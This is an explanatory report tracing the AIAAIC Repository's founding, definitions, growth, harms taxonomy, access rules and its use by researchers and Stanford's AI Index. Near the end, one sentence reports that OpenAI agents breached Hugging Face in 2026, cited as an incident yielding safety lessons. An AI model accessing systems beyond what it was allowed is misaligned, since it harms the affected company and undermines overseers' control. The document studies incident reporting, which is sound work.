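# The Founding and Growth of the AIAAIC Repository

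## What is the AIAAIC Repository, and why did a communications consultant start it?

The AIAAIC Repository is a public record of incidents and controversies involving artificial intelligence, algorithms and automation. Charlie Pownall, a communications consultant based in London, started it in June 2019 as a personal project. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and is also the name of the organisation that later grew around the Repository. The record is available as a Google Sheets spreadsheet and as a set of pages on AIAAIC's website. Anyone can read it or propose a case, though reviewers check each proposal before it appears.

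The material comes mainly from news coverage, along with research papers, legal documents and other published reports. The name covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a system can qualify even if its makers wouldn't call it AI. The word "automation" may have been added later, because the AI Incident Database, a separate incident record, lists the collection on its *Related Work* page as Pownall's "AI and Algorithmic Incidents and Controversies". In a description that appears in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, the data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine says the Repository also has entries for systems, such as the language model GPT-4, and for datasets, such as the face-photograph collection Labeled Faces in the Wild.

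Entry AIAAIC1449 is typical. Its headline, "Adobe trained Firefly AI model on competitor images", names a company and a practice that some people object to, but not anyone who was hurt. Firefly is Adobe's image generator. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found the entry by filtering the spreadsheet for events of 2024 with "Global" as the country. Besides the number, headline, date and place, an entry has fields for a description, the system's developer and deployer, the sector, the technology and its purpose, the harms, and a "media trigger".

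### A reputation adviser's project

Pownall came to AI from public relations. He began as a speechwriter and press officer at the European Commission, according to *About Charlie Pownall*, a biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books. He later managed global communications for the advertising group WPP and led digital work across Asia-Pacific for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. He also founded an online reputation consultancy. BRINK News' *Charlie Pownall* describes him as a "trouble-shooter" who helps clients build and defend their reputations.

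He also wrote on the same subject. Palgrave Macmillan published his book *Managing Online Reputation*, a guide to protecting a company on social media, in 2015. His profile on SpeakerHub, a directory of speakers, also lists pieces on handling online attacks in China and on the crisis communications after a toxic spill in Vietnam. Crisis communications means deciding what an organisation should tell the public, and when, after something goes wrong. The profile lists incident response and reputation risk among his areas of expertise.

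The standard account of the founding appears in *AIAAIC Repository*, an undated entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry describes the Repository of June 2019 as a "private, professional project" for understanding the reputational risks of AI. Reputational risk is the chance that an organisation loses public trust or standing because of something it does or is linked to. According to the catalogue's disclaimer, the descriptions come from the tools' originators and the OECD has not vetted them. The account is therefore best read as AIAAIC's own, written after the project had become public.

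Better evidence comes from a short summary of the project that Pownall published on 28 March 2020, nine months after the start, in *AI reputational risk management* (Pownall, 2020). He listed risks including unfair algorithms, malfunctions, misuse of personal data, cyberattacks, job losses and malicious deepfakes, and predicted that such risks would become "more reputational in nature" as AI spread and public opinion hardened. He wrote that the AI industry had made some headway on ethics, risk managers were studying AI as a risk, and public relations people were studying it as a communications matter, but that little existed on the reputational threats AI posed or on how to manage them after an incident or crisis. So he was gathering examples of AI controversies for an initial report, and possibly a quantitative study and a white paper. He invited others to contribute if their contributions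 were "fair, accurate and supportable".

One reason a communications consultant would want a collection like this is that organisations prepare crisis plans before they need them, and a plan can cover only the events its author can imagine. Past cases show planners who complained first, how the complaint reached the press and what the company said in reply. Saïd Business School, at the University of Oxford, uses the Apple credit card, launched in 2019, as an example in a study of how AI failures damage reputations. The card gave men larger credit lines than women, and in one reported case a technology entrepreneur received a limit twenty times that of his wife, whose credit score was higher. Such a story is easy to retell, and a company that had never considered it would have to improvise its answer.

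Pownall did not spell out this reasoning in 2020, beyond the remark about managing an incident or crisis, but a later statement fits it well. In *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), a notice in Influence, the magazine of Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, AIAAIC listed incident response and crisis plans among the things people used the Repository to develop. The plan for a quantitative study also has a precedent in his earlier work. Discussing his book on the On Brand podcast's *Managing Your Brand Reputation Online with Charlie Pownall*, he said that anyone looking at risks would want to quantify them. Doing that requires enough cases to count.

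### Was transparency a founding motive?

AIAAIC's later statements put transparency at the centre of its work, by which it means people knowing when a system is used on them, how it works and what effects it has. The early documents do not show that the project began with this aim. The OECD entry gives reputational risk as the only purpose in 2019. Pownall's summary of March 2020 gives a long list of AI's dangers but does not mention transparency. The clearest early statement of the transparency aim is the Influence notice of August 2021, more than two years after the project began.

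An article Pownall published on 27 May 2019, days before the project started, complicates this a little. It was about winning the trust of regulators and customers under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to the summary in CPO Magazine's *Charlie Pownall*, privacy regulators take seriously any threat to the "twin principles of openness and honesty", and trust and reputation are becoming central. Pownall was clearly thinking about openness by then, but the article is about privacy rather than AI, and openness appears there as a way for a business to keep the confidence of others, which is a reputation adviser's reason for valuing it. In 2021, AIAAIC argued instead that the public is owed an explanation whether or not a company gains by giving one.

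The two concerns also overlap. In Saïd Business School's cases, 14 per cent of the reputational damage from AI failures arose from decisions that nobody could explain to the people affected, such as a refused loan or an insurance price. Anyone collecting AI controversies to study reputation would soon have found that opacity caused some of them. The second aim may have grown out of the first in this way, though Pownall has left no known account of the change.

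The available evidence suggests that Pownall started the repository because of concerns about reputational risk, and that transparency became a declared aim sometime between March 2020 and August 2021. No 2019 statement by Pownall about the project's purpose has been found, and one could change this conclusion. His more recent writing is a poor guide to what he thought then. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (March 2025) argued that a focus on risk lets corporations "deflect accountability" for damage their systems have already done, but five years earlier he had been collecting cases to help organisations manage risk.

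### What counts as an incident

The Repository's origins affect what it contains, as a comparison with the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate record whose website also carries Pownall's collection, shows. Sean McGregor started the AIID with sponsorship from Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and it opened to the public in November 2020. He took his models from engineering. *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement, cites aviation, where decades of learning from incidents had cut fatalities eightyfold since 1970, and the public list of known software vulnerabilities that the cybersecurity industry relies on. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI harms, lists the intended users as product managers, risk officers and engineers. McGregor wanted them to avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

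For that purpose, the AIID defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, illustrate near harm with the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked. To count a case as an incident, editors must also be able to say that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

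AIAAIC defines an incident differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 reported incidents, quotes the definition as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger')" that comes to public notice as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". This definition does not require harm, although a loss or an emergency will usually involve some. Both databases depend on public reports, so neither can record an event that nobody has reported, but only AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to become public.

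"Controversy", the other half of the name, widens the scope further to include a public dispute or backlash over a system, whether or not anyone has shown damage. AIAAIC comes closest to defining the term in its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which particularly invites cases with demonstrable harm and cases in which a system's real or perceived opacity helped cause "a controversy or backlash".

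The Adobe entry shows the difference in practice. It belongs in the AIAAIC Repository because the training of Firefly became a public controversy, though whether it was also a "disruption" or a "crisis" is debatable. An AIID editor would have more trouble including it, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an incident merely because someone collected data to train an AI system, and they exclude plain criticism of a product. People objected to Adobe's choice of training images, not to anything Firefly did afterwards, so the case would probably fall outside the AIID's incidents. If a photographer had alleged a specific loss caused by the model, the AIID might include it, since it accepts allegations and counts damage to intangible property. Agarwal and Nene likewise say that the Adobe entry raises questions of ethics and possible copyright infringement, and that whether it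 is an AI incident depends on the definition used.

AIAAIC has since moved some way towards the harm-based view. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes a 2025 version of AIAAIC's definition, which adds the condition that the event "causes or potentially causes harm". Under this wording, the Adobe case would need at least a plausible victim, and the owners of the images would presumably qualify. "Potentially" can cover any harm that might one day follow, so it is much broader than the AIID's "near harm", which requires a chain of events that something outside the system interrupted.

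The wording of the original definition may well reflect Pownall's consulting work, but this is an inference, and no source confirms it. "Disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" resembles the vocabulary of crisis management more than that of safety engineering, as does the idea of a "trigger" that makes a problem public. The questions on AIAAIC's form are similar, covering when the case happened or escalated, where it began and spread, and which organisations it affected. However, the papers that quote the definition date from 2025 and 2026, so the definition could be years younger than the Repository.

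The word "sudden" affects which harms are recorded. Li and colleagues point out that both databases treat an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as the devaluation of human creativity, are unlikely to appear in either. AIAAIC also records "issues", which may cover some of what the definition of an incident leaves out. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counts 1,009 incidents and 411 issues separately for September 2024, and mentions job displacement and environmental damage among the Repository's concerns.

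The AIID uses "issue" more narrowly than AIAAIC does. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, 2022) introduced the AI issue as a notice that an incident is likely unless the people deploying AI systems act to prevent it. The AIID now defines it as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. AIAAIC's spreadsheet has a column for the type of entry and another headed "Issue(s)", and its submission form uses "issue" for the theme of a case, such as privacy or surveillance. An entry of the type "incident" can therefore have an issue listed without being classed as an issue itself, so counts of issues in the two databases measure different things.

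## How did a private list become a public spreadsheet and website?

The Repository became public in two steps. By November 2020 Pownall had a list of cases on his own website, and by August 2021 the project had its present name and a separate site. No known source gives an exact date for either step. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives only AIAAIC's undated remark that the private project "evolved" into an open one.

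### From a personal website to aiaaic.org

The earliest public trace of the collection is the summary of 28 March 2020, in which Pownall asked readers to send him examples for a planned report. He did not mention a list that they could consult. One was online by November, when *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the paper that introduced the AIID, cited a page on charliepownall.com called "AI and algorithmic incidents and controversies". If the list was still private in late March, Pownall made it public between then and November. But he may have put it online earlier without mentioning it in the summary, so the only firm limits are June 2019 and November 2020.

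McGregor knew of two similar lists, one by Catherine Olsson, who worked in technology, and one by Patrick Hall, who worked in legal practice. He wrote that Olsson, Hall and Pownall used Google Docs and GitHub, a site for sharing software code. Hall's list was on GitHub, so Pownall's was probably already a Google document, as the Repository's spreadsheet is now.

McGregor called these efforts admirable but thought they were hard for AI developers to use. To find out whether a similar product had failed before, a developer had to page through lists of links. The lists were also incomplete, and each reflected one person's view of AI failures. They had no standard reference numbers like those the cybersecurity industry gives to software flaws, and no full-text search like that of the US aviation accident records.

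Pownall nevertheless helped to fill the new database. In his acknowledgements, McGregor thanked the people who had submitted incidents and named five, including Pownall, who had collected many. The AIID then had more than 1,000 reports, often several to an incident, but McGregor did not say how many came from Pownall. Because Pownall contributed to both records, they probably overlapped from the start, and a case that appears in both may have come from a single search.

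The name AIAAIC and the address aiaaic.org appear in the notice that Influence published on 10 August 2021. The notice does not spell out the letters, but it gives the subject as "AI, algorithms and automation". The separate website therefore opened between November 2020 and that date. "Automation" probably entered the name in the same period, though not necessarily when the website opened. The abbreviation could be older than the word "automation", because "AI and Algorithmic Incidents and Controversies" also shortens to AIAAIC if only the first "and" is counted. Pownall may have kept the letters and found a new word to fit them, but this is a guess, and he has left no known explanation of the change.

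### The spreadsheet and the web pages

Each row of the spreadsheet is one entry, with a link to a longer description on AIAAIC's website, as Singer-Vine explains in the passage that beSpacific reprinted. The website has a search bar and arranges entries by the year in which AIAAIC added them, according to AIAAIC's description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The spreadsheet suits people who want to sort cases by country, industry or technology, although in July 2024 AIAAIC told users on the front sheet to make their own copy before filtering it.

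Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the spreadsheet's columns with those of the AIID and of Where in the World Is AI?, a map of helpful and harmful uses of AI. They listed the spreadsheet's columns as identification number, description or title, year, country, sector, operator, purpose, general issues and transparency issues. AIAAIC had announced transparency as an aim a year earlier, and by 2022 it was part of how the spreadsheet sorted cases. Neither of the other databases had a column for it. The AIID recorded much more about harm, including lives lost, financial cost and overall severity. Turri and Dzombak concluded that all three databases recorded the sector of an incident well but lacked critical information about the causes and effects of harm and the responses to it.

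*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, which gives counts for September 2024, lists more columns. They include the fields described earlier and divide harms into two groups. "External" harms fall on individuals, society or the environment. "Internal" harms are strategic or reputational, operational, financial, and legal or regulatory, and presumably fall on the organisation responsible. Five years after Pownall began, the repository still had separate columns for his original interest, the harm an AI failure does to a company.

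The same paper criticises the Repository for having no field for incident summaries. This is true of the spreadsheet, but the linked web pages include summaries. The missing field for affected parties is a more serious gap, because researchers cannot filter the entries by who was hurt.

Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, interviewed Pownall in the summer of 2021 and updated their account in November 2023. By then AIAAIC sorted entries into four types:

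- An incident is a sudden event that becomes public, as described earlier. Rodrigues and colleagues took the definition from an AIAAIC page of November 2023, so its crisis-management wording is at least that old.
- An issue is a publicly raised concern about a system, without evidence of a public incident or recognised harm.
- A system is a technology programme, project or product, together with its governance.
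- A data entry is for a dataset that someone has shown to be, for example, inaccurate, biased or overly intrusive.

An entry of any type can also list several issues, in the sense of themes. In 2022 Rodrigues and colleagues counted 361 mentions of privacy, 307 of accuracy or reliability, 206 of bias or discrimination and 178 of safety. These total 1,052, but Turri and Dzombak put the whole Repository at just over 850 entries that year, so adding up the issues counts some entries more than once.

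### How a case enters the Repository

Members of the public can propose a case through the online form, which reflects AIAAIC's special interest in harm and opacity. Submitters must give their real name and email address, which AIAAIC promises to keep strictly confidential, and include links to trusted coverage.

The AIID accepts anonymous submissions. Turri and Dzombak argue that anonymity may encourage reporting, especially from developers who fear for their reputations, and they cite a confidential aviation system that has collected more than a million reports. But AIAAIC's requirement for published links probably matters more than its requirement for a name. An engineer who had seen a failure that no journalist had covered could not supply those links, even if AIAAIC promised confidentiality.

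AIAAIC also searches for cases itself, using Google Alerts, news feeds and newsletters. Rodrigues and colleagues describe six steps: detection, assessment, classification, summarisation, approval by the managing editor, and publication. Mainstream outlets such as Reuters or the Financial Times, not just the technical press, must have covered the case. AIAAIC keeps doubtful cases on a separate "pending" page until it has assessed them.

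Pownall, the managing editor, also assesses complaints, and AIAAIC publishes the decisions on its website. Rodrigues and colleagues found no detailed procedure for contesting an entry in any of the four databases they studied, but at AIAAIC the same person approves entries and hears objections to them. In 2020, McGregor remarked that the early lists reflected individual viewpoints. This was still partly true of AIAAIC three years later, although contributors now shared the work and AIAAIC had published its rules.

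### Terms of access

In August 2021 AIAAIC offered the whole Repository under a Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires users to credit the source. Members of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations were told in a notice in Influence that they could copy, adapt and redistribute it. The notice did not mention any restricted data.

At some point between August 2021 and November 2023, AIAAIC began restricting some of the data to "Premium" members. Membership was free, but applicants had to provide certain information about themselves. In November 2023, members could see hidden columns on external and internal impacts, download the full Repository, comment on entries and make small corrections. The front sheet of July 2024 shows the same arrangement, with collections of entries by topic also restricted to members.

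The restriction may also explain part of what Turri and Dzombak found in 2022. They listed no columns for the Repository under the causes or impacts of harm, and treated its two issue columns as its description of harm. AIAAIC may not have recorded impacts then, or may have recorded them in columns only members could see.

It is unclear whether the rule still holds. The latest direct evidence is a note in *Standardised schema* that only Premium members could see the data on harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (May 2025) describes access to the Repository's data as free, but Premium membership was also free, so the rule could still have applied.

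### What the counts show

Most of the published counts are rounded, and they do not all cover the same things. The largest comes from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). The paper, which Pownall co-wrote, proposes an AIAAIC working group's new classification of harms.

| Date | Count | What was counted | Source |
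|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 700+ | "Negative events" since 2012 | Influence |
| 2022 | Over 850 | Examples | Turri and Dzombak |
| Undated, March 2023 or later | 1,000+ | Entries | beSpacific |
| November 2023 | Almost 1,200 | Entries | Rodrigues and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 1,500+ | Incidents and issues | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| September 2024 | 1,009 and 411 | Incidents and issues, separately | *Standardised schema* |

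The figure of 1,000+ comes from Singer-Vine's description, which mentions GPT-4 and so was written no earlier than March 2023, when that model was released. The Repository passed 1,000 entries after Turri and Dzombak's 2022 count and by November 2023. No itemised count later than September 2024 is known.

The last two rows do not agree. The 1,009 incidents and 411 issues add up to 1,420, at least 80 fewer than the total published two months earlier. The most likely explanation is that Abercrombie and colleagues used "incidents and issues" loosely for every entry, including systems and datasets, while *Standardised schema* counted only incidents and issues. The Repository's numbering is consistent with this. *Standardised schema* cites entry AIAAIC1724, so if AIAAIC numbers its entries in order, it had used at least 1,724 numbers by the time the paper was written, about 300 more than the incidents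 and issues combined. Systems and datasets could account for some of those 300, and deleted entries or cases added after September could account for the rest. The two published totals may also differ because AIAAIC removed or merged entries over the summer, or because the figure of 1,500 was an estimate.

Because of this discrepancy, the evidence is too weak to show that the Repository grew faster in 2024, though it roughly doubled in three years on either count. Between August 2021 and November 2023 it gained roughly 500 entries, or about 18 a month. If it then reached 1,500 by July 2024, the pace doubled to nearly 40 a month. If it had only 1,420 entries in September 2024, the pace hardly changed, at about 22 a month. That rate is probably too low, because the November 2023 count may include systems and datasets that the September 2024 count leaves out.

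Even an exact count would not measure how often AI systems go wrong. Pownall began collecting in 2019, but the Repository covers events from 2012 onwards, so an increase in any year can include old cases that were only recently added. The totals also depend on how much the press writes about AI, how much time the editors have and how broadly they define an incident. For instance, *Standardised schema* argues that the smog at xAI's data centre did not result from the use of AI and should not count as an AI incident. The column for when an event occurred is a better guide to change over time than the size of the Repository, though it also reflects what journalists chose to cover.

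The counts are better evidence of how much material AIAAIC had to handle. Its entries drew on more than 8,100 news stories and other reports in November 2023 and an estimated 10,000 or more by July 2024, about seven per entry on both dates. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote that the Repository was by then becoming difficult to manage because its categories were too limited and technologies such as generative AI had brought new kinds of harm.

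## How did a personal project become an organisation?

On 10 August 2021, in its notice in Influence, AIAAIC introduced itself to public relations professionals as "an independent, nonpartisan, non-profit initiative" that argues for openness about AI and algorithms. The notice is the earliest known text to present AIAAIC as a body with its own aims. It does not mention Pownall, and it describes collecting cases as only "one way" AIAAIC pursues those aims. By July 2024 the front sheet of the spreadsheet was labelled "An AIAAIC project", so the list had become one activity of the organisation that grew out of it.

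### The 2021 statement

AIAAIC wrote that everyone should know when they are using an AI or algorithmic system, and when such a system is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them. People should also understand how the system works and what impact it has, and have clear, timely information for making decisions. AIAAIC complained that the many published principles on AI ethics were proving awkward in practice, partly because a system's purpose and workings are easy to hide. Users and legislators often had little idea what a system did until it backfired or a leak, hack, lawsuit or freedom of information request exposed it.

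Unlike the study of reputational risk, which starts from the company, this statement starts from the person affected. Someone studying the reputational risk of the Apple credit card would want to know how the complaint about women's credit limits spread and whether the company's reply calmed it. Under AIAAIC's 2021 standard, what matters is whether applicants knew that an algorithm was setting their limits and could find out why it chose a particular figure, so a company could handle the press well and still fall short.

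The older purpose remained. The notice still offers the data for incident response and crisis plans, and lists "household name multinationals" among the users. This may reflect the readership as much as AIAAIC's priorities, since many members of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations write such plans for a living. In any case, the licence gave companies and campaigners the same freedom to use the record, whether to defend a company or to campaign against it.

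AIAAIC also asked for volunteers to add cases to the Repository, research trends and good practice in transparency, or make the case to "opinion-formers and decision-makers". The last task was advocacy, which Pownall's March 2020 plans for a report and a white paper had not included. Cardwell's *How data is helping to understand the terrible harms of artificial intelligence* quotes AIAAIC as still seeking to "support the case for greater transparency and openness". The article is undated but mentions the fake Joe Biden phone calls of January 2024.

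### The harms taxonomy

AIAAIC's first large collective work was a classification of the harms caused by AI and related systems. AIAAIC put out an open call in June 2023, and more than 25 volunteers took part in a personal capacity. The Repository's old categories had become too limited. Abercrombie and colleagues also argued that most existing taxonomies served practitioners and governments, and that the public, who suffer many of the harms, could not easily use them. They called their approach "outside-in" because it began with reported effects on people rather than weaknesses in a system's design.

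The group met at least once every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus, a method it took from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Under this method, a group must answer every serious objection but can go ahead without satisfying every objector, and it does not vote.

The volunteers began by emailing about 50 users of the Repository, including people at Mozilla, University College London and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to ask what they used it for and what it lacked. Some were members of the working group and the rest had taken part in an AIAAIC user survey in 2023, so the answers came from people who already cared about the project. The group then reviewed other taxonomies and several human rights charters, wrote a first version of its own taxonomy and showed it to outside experts.

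The volunteers ran nine rounds of testing from February to April 2024. Using a tool they had built, they made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents from the Repository, or about 26 per incident. They compared their choices to find disagreements and rewrote the definitions week by week. The tool also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

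The result has nine types of harm, which divide into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over decisions, identity or creative work |
| Physical | Injury to people or damage to property |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health, including addiction and harassment |
| Reputational | Damage to the standing of a person, group or organisation |
| Financial and business | Lost income, livelihoods or opportunities, and damage to businesses |
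| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination, loss of privacy, denial of benefits or due process |
| Societal and cultural | Damage to communities, such as job losses and unreliable information |
| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, damage to institutions and government services |
| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment |

An annotator can assign several harms to one incident, marking each as "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it happened or "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends on what journalists and researchers have written, because AIAAIC does not establish the harm itself. For the Adobe entry, an annotator might choose "IP/copyright loss", which the group placed under autonomy, and would then have to decide whether the coverage stated a loss or only implied one.

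Pownall began collecting cases because of reputation, but it became just one of nine types of harm in the taxonomy, with only two specific harms under it. These are defamation and loss of confidence or trust, and the group limited the second to "misleading or unfair" changes in how others see a person or organisation. Under this wording, a company that loses public trust because its system did discriminate has suffered no reputational harm. The taxonomy also defines harm as damage to "third-parties", which puts the people affected by a system ahead of its owner.

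Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledged that nobody outside the group had tested this first version, so they could not say how usable it would be for people who had not helped to write it. The work had taken dozens of people hundreds of hours, and they thought this level of effort might not be sustainable. They had adopted alpha as a sign of progress but published no scores, so readers cannot tell how often the annotators agreed.

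Another project has since used a language model to label harms with less human work. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model rates the harm from each incident in the AIID in 13 categories, and agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. Ten of the categories come from the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such automation could solve AIAAIC's labour problem, but it would fit poorly with the group's plan to make annotation an open "citizen science" project.

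The group included lawyers, journalists, sociologists and computer scientists, but 15 of the paper's 16 authors gave an affiliation in Europe or North America. The other worked for India's Department of Telecommunications. Pownall told Cardwell that the Repository is "mostly western-focused and reflects the biases of its contributors".

### The dispute over risks and harms

In March 2025 Pownall and Maki Kanayama, a privacy counsel and AIAAIC contributor, took a public position on a question the taxonomy had raised. They argued that industry and academia regularly confuse risks, which they defined as negative impacts that will occur, with harms, which have already occurred. Their definition of risk is too strong, since a risk may never come about, but the distinction is real. One of their examples was a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe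 is not itself an injury and only may lead to one.

They also complained about how AIAAIC's own work was treated. By their account, the International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, described the harms taxonomy as a taxonomy of hazards, meaning future threats. If so, that description contradicts the paper, which plainly states that the taxonomy deals with harms "as distinguished from causes or risks". But other parts of the paper could cause some confusion. It describes the group's task as a taxonomy of "near-term risks and harms", and annotators can record harms that are only potential. Its list of specific harms also includes over-reliance on technology, which is arguably a cause of harm, much like Microsoft's fail-safes.

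Pownall and Kanayama thought the confusion could misguide legislation, besides helping companies avoid accountability. They recommended audits for bias, laws requiring transparency in AI decisions and independent bodies to monitor harms. They wanted research on long-term risks to continue without crowding out present problems.

The case for studying dangers before anyone is hurt comes partly from aviation. When Partnership on AI launched the AIID, it explained that an incident in aviation is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. Investigators learn from events in which nobody was hurt, and a record limited to completed harms would omit those lessons. AI now has comparable cases. In 2026 OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a limited, voluntary investigation produced concrete safety lessons, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier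 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California officials nevertheless said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he thinks legal risk is one reason companies have not shared incidents as he had hoped. A person who sues for damages must establish a harm, so a company's frank record of the harms its AI has done could be used as evidence against it. He advised companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and governments to start with security incidents, where sharing is already customary. He also wants a "blameless" culture like aviation's, while Pownall and Kanayama want to hold companies accountable.

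On both arguments, companies have a motive to avoid the word "harm", but the remedies differ because the two records need different things from companies. McGregor hopes companies will contribute what they know, so their fear of lawsuits matters a great deal to him. AIAAIC works from published sources and can document a harm without the company's cooperation, but then it lacks the company's account of what went wrong inside the system.

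A database can keep the terms apart and still record risks. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database of news reports, defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident and lets users view hazards, incidents or both, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). AIAAIC's own "issue" entries can already cover concerns without a recognised harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used AIAAIC cases of confirmed harm alongside others that posed risks and were under government investigation or public criticism. Hoffmann and Frase argue that records of past harm also aid prevention by helping people detect new kinds of harm early and direct preventive resources where they are most needed. Pownall and Kanayama therefore have a good case for separate labels, though there is no good case for recording harms alone,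 which they did not propose.

### Legal form, money and staff

AIAAIC calls itself a "non-profit", but the term does not establish a legal status. In Britain, a group that does not distribute profits can be a registered charity, a company limited by guarantee or a community interest company. It can also be an unincorporated association, a group of people with an agreed purpose that need not register as a company. No known source gives AIAAIC's legal form, a registration number, or the names of any directors or trustees. It could still be registered, perhaps under another name or in another country.

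A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative (RAIC) runs the AI Incident Database. The database's *RAIC holds first all hands meeting* lists eight full-time and part-time staff, including an executive director, a database editor and several engineers. No similar list is known for AIAAIC.

Even less is known about AIAAIC's funding. Its entry in the OECD catalogue describes the Repository as "independent of government and industry" but does not explain who pays for it, and no accounts or list of donors are known. Abercrombie and colleagues say that the taxonomy had no financial support from companies or governments, though this does not cover AIAAIC's other costs. The claim is plausible because volunteers did the work, but some of them had ties to industry or government. One author worked at a Volkswagen research laboratory and another for the Indian government. In July 2024 the front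 sheet had links for volunteers and partners but none for donations, whereas McGregor ends his 2026 essay by asking readers to donate to the AIID.

Pownall may have met the running costs himself, though no source confirms this. His SpeakerHub profile, which is undated and may be older than AIAAIC, lists him as managing director of CPC & Associates and does not mention AIAAIC. It refers to "recent work defending Huawei", the Chinese technology company, against false news stories. An editor who also advises companies on their reputations could face a conflict of interest if a client appeared in the Repository, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

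His role in AIAAIC is clearer. The biographical note to his article with Kanayama calls him its "founder and managing editor", so he still held that post in March 2025. The taxonomy paper lists AIAAIC as the affiliation for him alone. Volunteers shaped the taxonomy by consensus, but no known source shows that they have a similar say over which cases enter the Repository. In 2023, cases still needed his approval.

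It is not unusual in this field for a founder to be in charge. McGregor, for example, is now executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative. But the AIID has had a separate database editor, and no known source names a successor to Pownall at the Repository.

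## When did outside researchers begin to rely on it, and what are its limits?

The earliest known study to analyse the Repository's cases is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, published in June 2022. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI ethics usually assume that the systems work, when many do not. They used the many examples in AIAAIC's spreadsheet to show how systems fail.

Abercrombie and colleagues later wrote that the study drew 283 cases of AI failure from the Repository. The original paper supports this, though Raji and colleagues wrote that they "partly relied on" the spreadsheet. They began with more than 800 cases and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure had caused the harm. They probably wrote "partly" because they afterwards chose the paper's examples from the press and academic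 literature.

They then tagged each case with a cause of failure and merged the tags into four groups: impossible tasks (such as judging criminality from a face), engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after release, and false or inflated claims about a product. Their filter had removed about two-thirds of the spreadsheet. For example, a surveillance system that identifies people accurately can cause a controversy without failing in their sense.

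### The AI Index and the 26-fold rise

The Repository reached a much larger audience in April 2023 through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2023* listed among its ten main findings that incidents of AI misuse were "rapidly rising", based on a 26-times increase in the Repository's count of incidents and controversies since 2012.

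The underlying chapter, *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), is more careful and compares two single years, 2012 and 2021. Its chart gives a figure of 260 for 2021, so a 26-fold rise implies about ten cases in 2012. The chart plots the years between without printing their values. Because the 2012 number is so small, finding ten more cases from that year would have reduced the rise to 13-fold.

Ngo left out 2022 because AIAAIC took a long time to vet new cases. She thought the rise probably reflected both wider use of AI and growing awareness of its misuse, and she warned that older incidents might be underreported because tracking had improved. A summary by Stanford HAI (2023) repeated both explanations, and The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023), a news article about the report, said that many cases in the early years had probably gone unreported. But "misuse"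 was a poor label for the whole count, because AIAAIC also records disputes in which nobody has shown any damage.

Stanford switched to the AIID in the next edition. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) cited the AIID's count of 123 incidents for 2023, 32.3 per cent more than for 2022, and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote, as "another database of AI incidents". Reuel gave no reason for the change, and no explanation from Stanford or AIAAIC is known. Stanford may have wanted more recent data, since AIAAIC's vetting had forced Ngo to stop at 2021, while the AIID had a figure for the year that had just ended. Stanford may also have preferred the AIID's definition, which requires harm or near harm.

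The AI Index has continued to use the AIID. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, alongside figures from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

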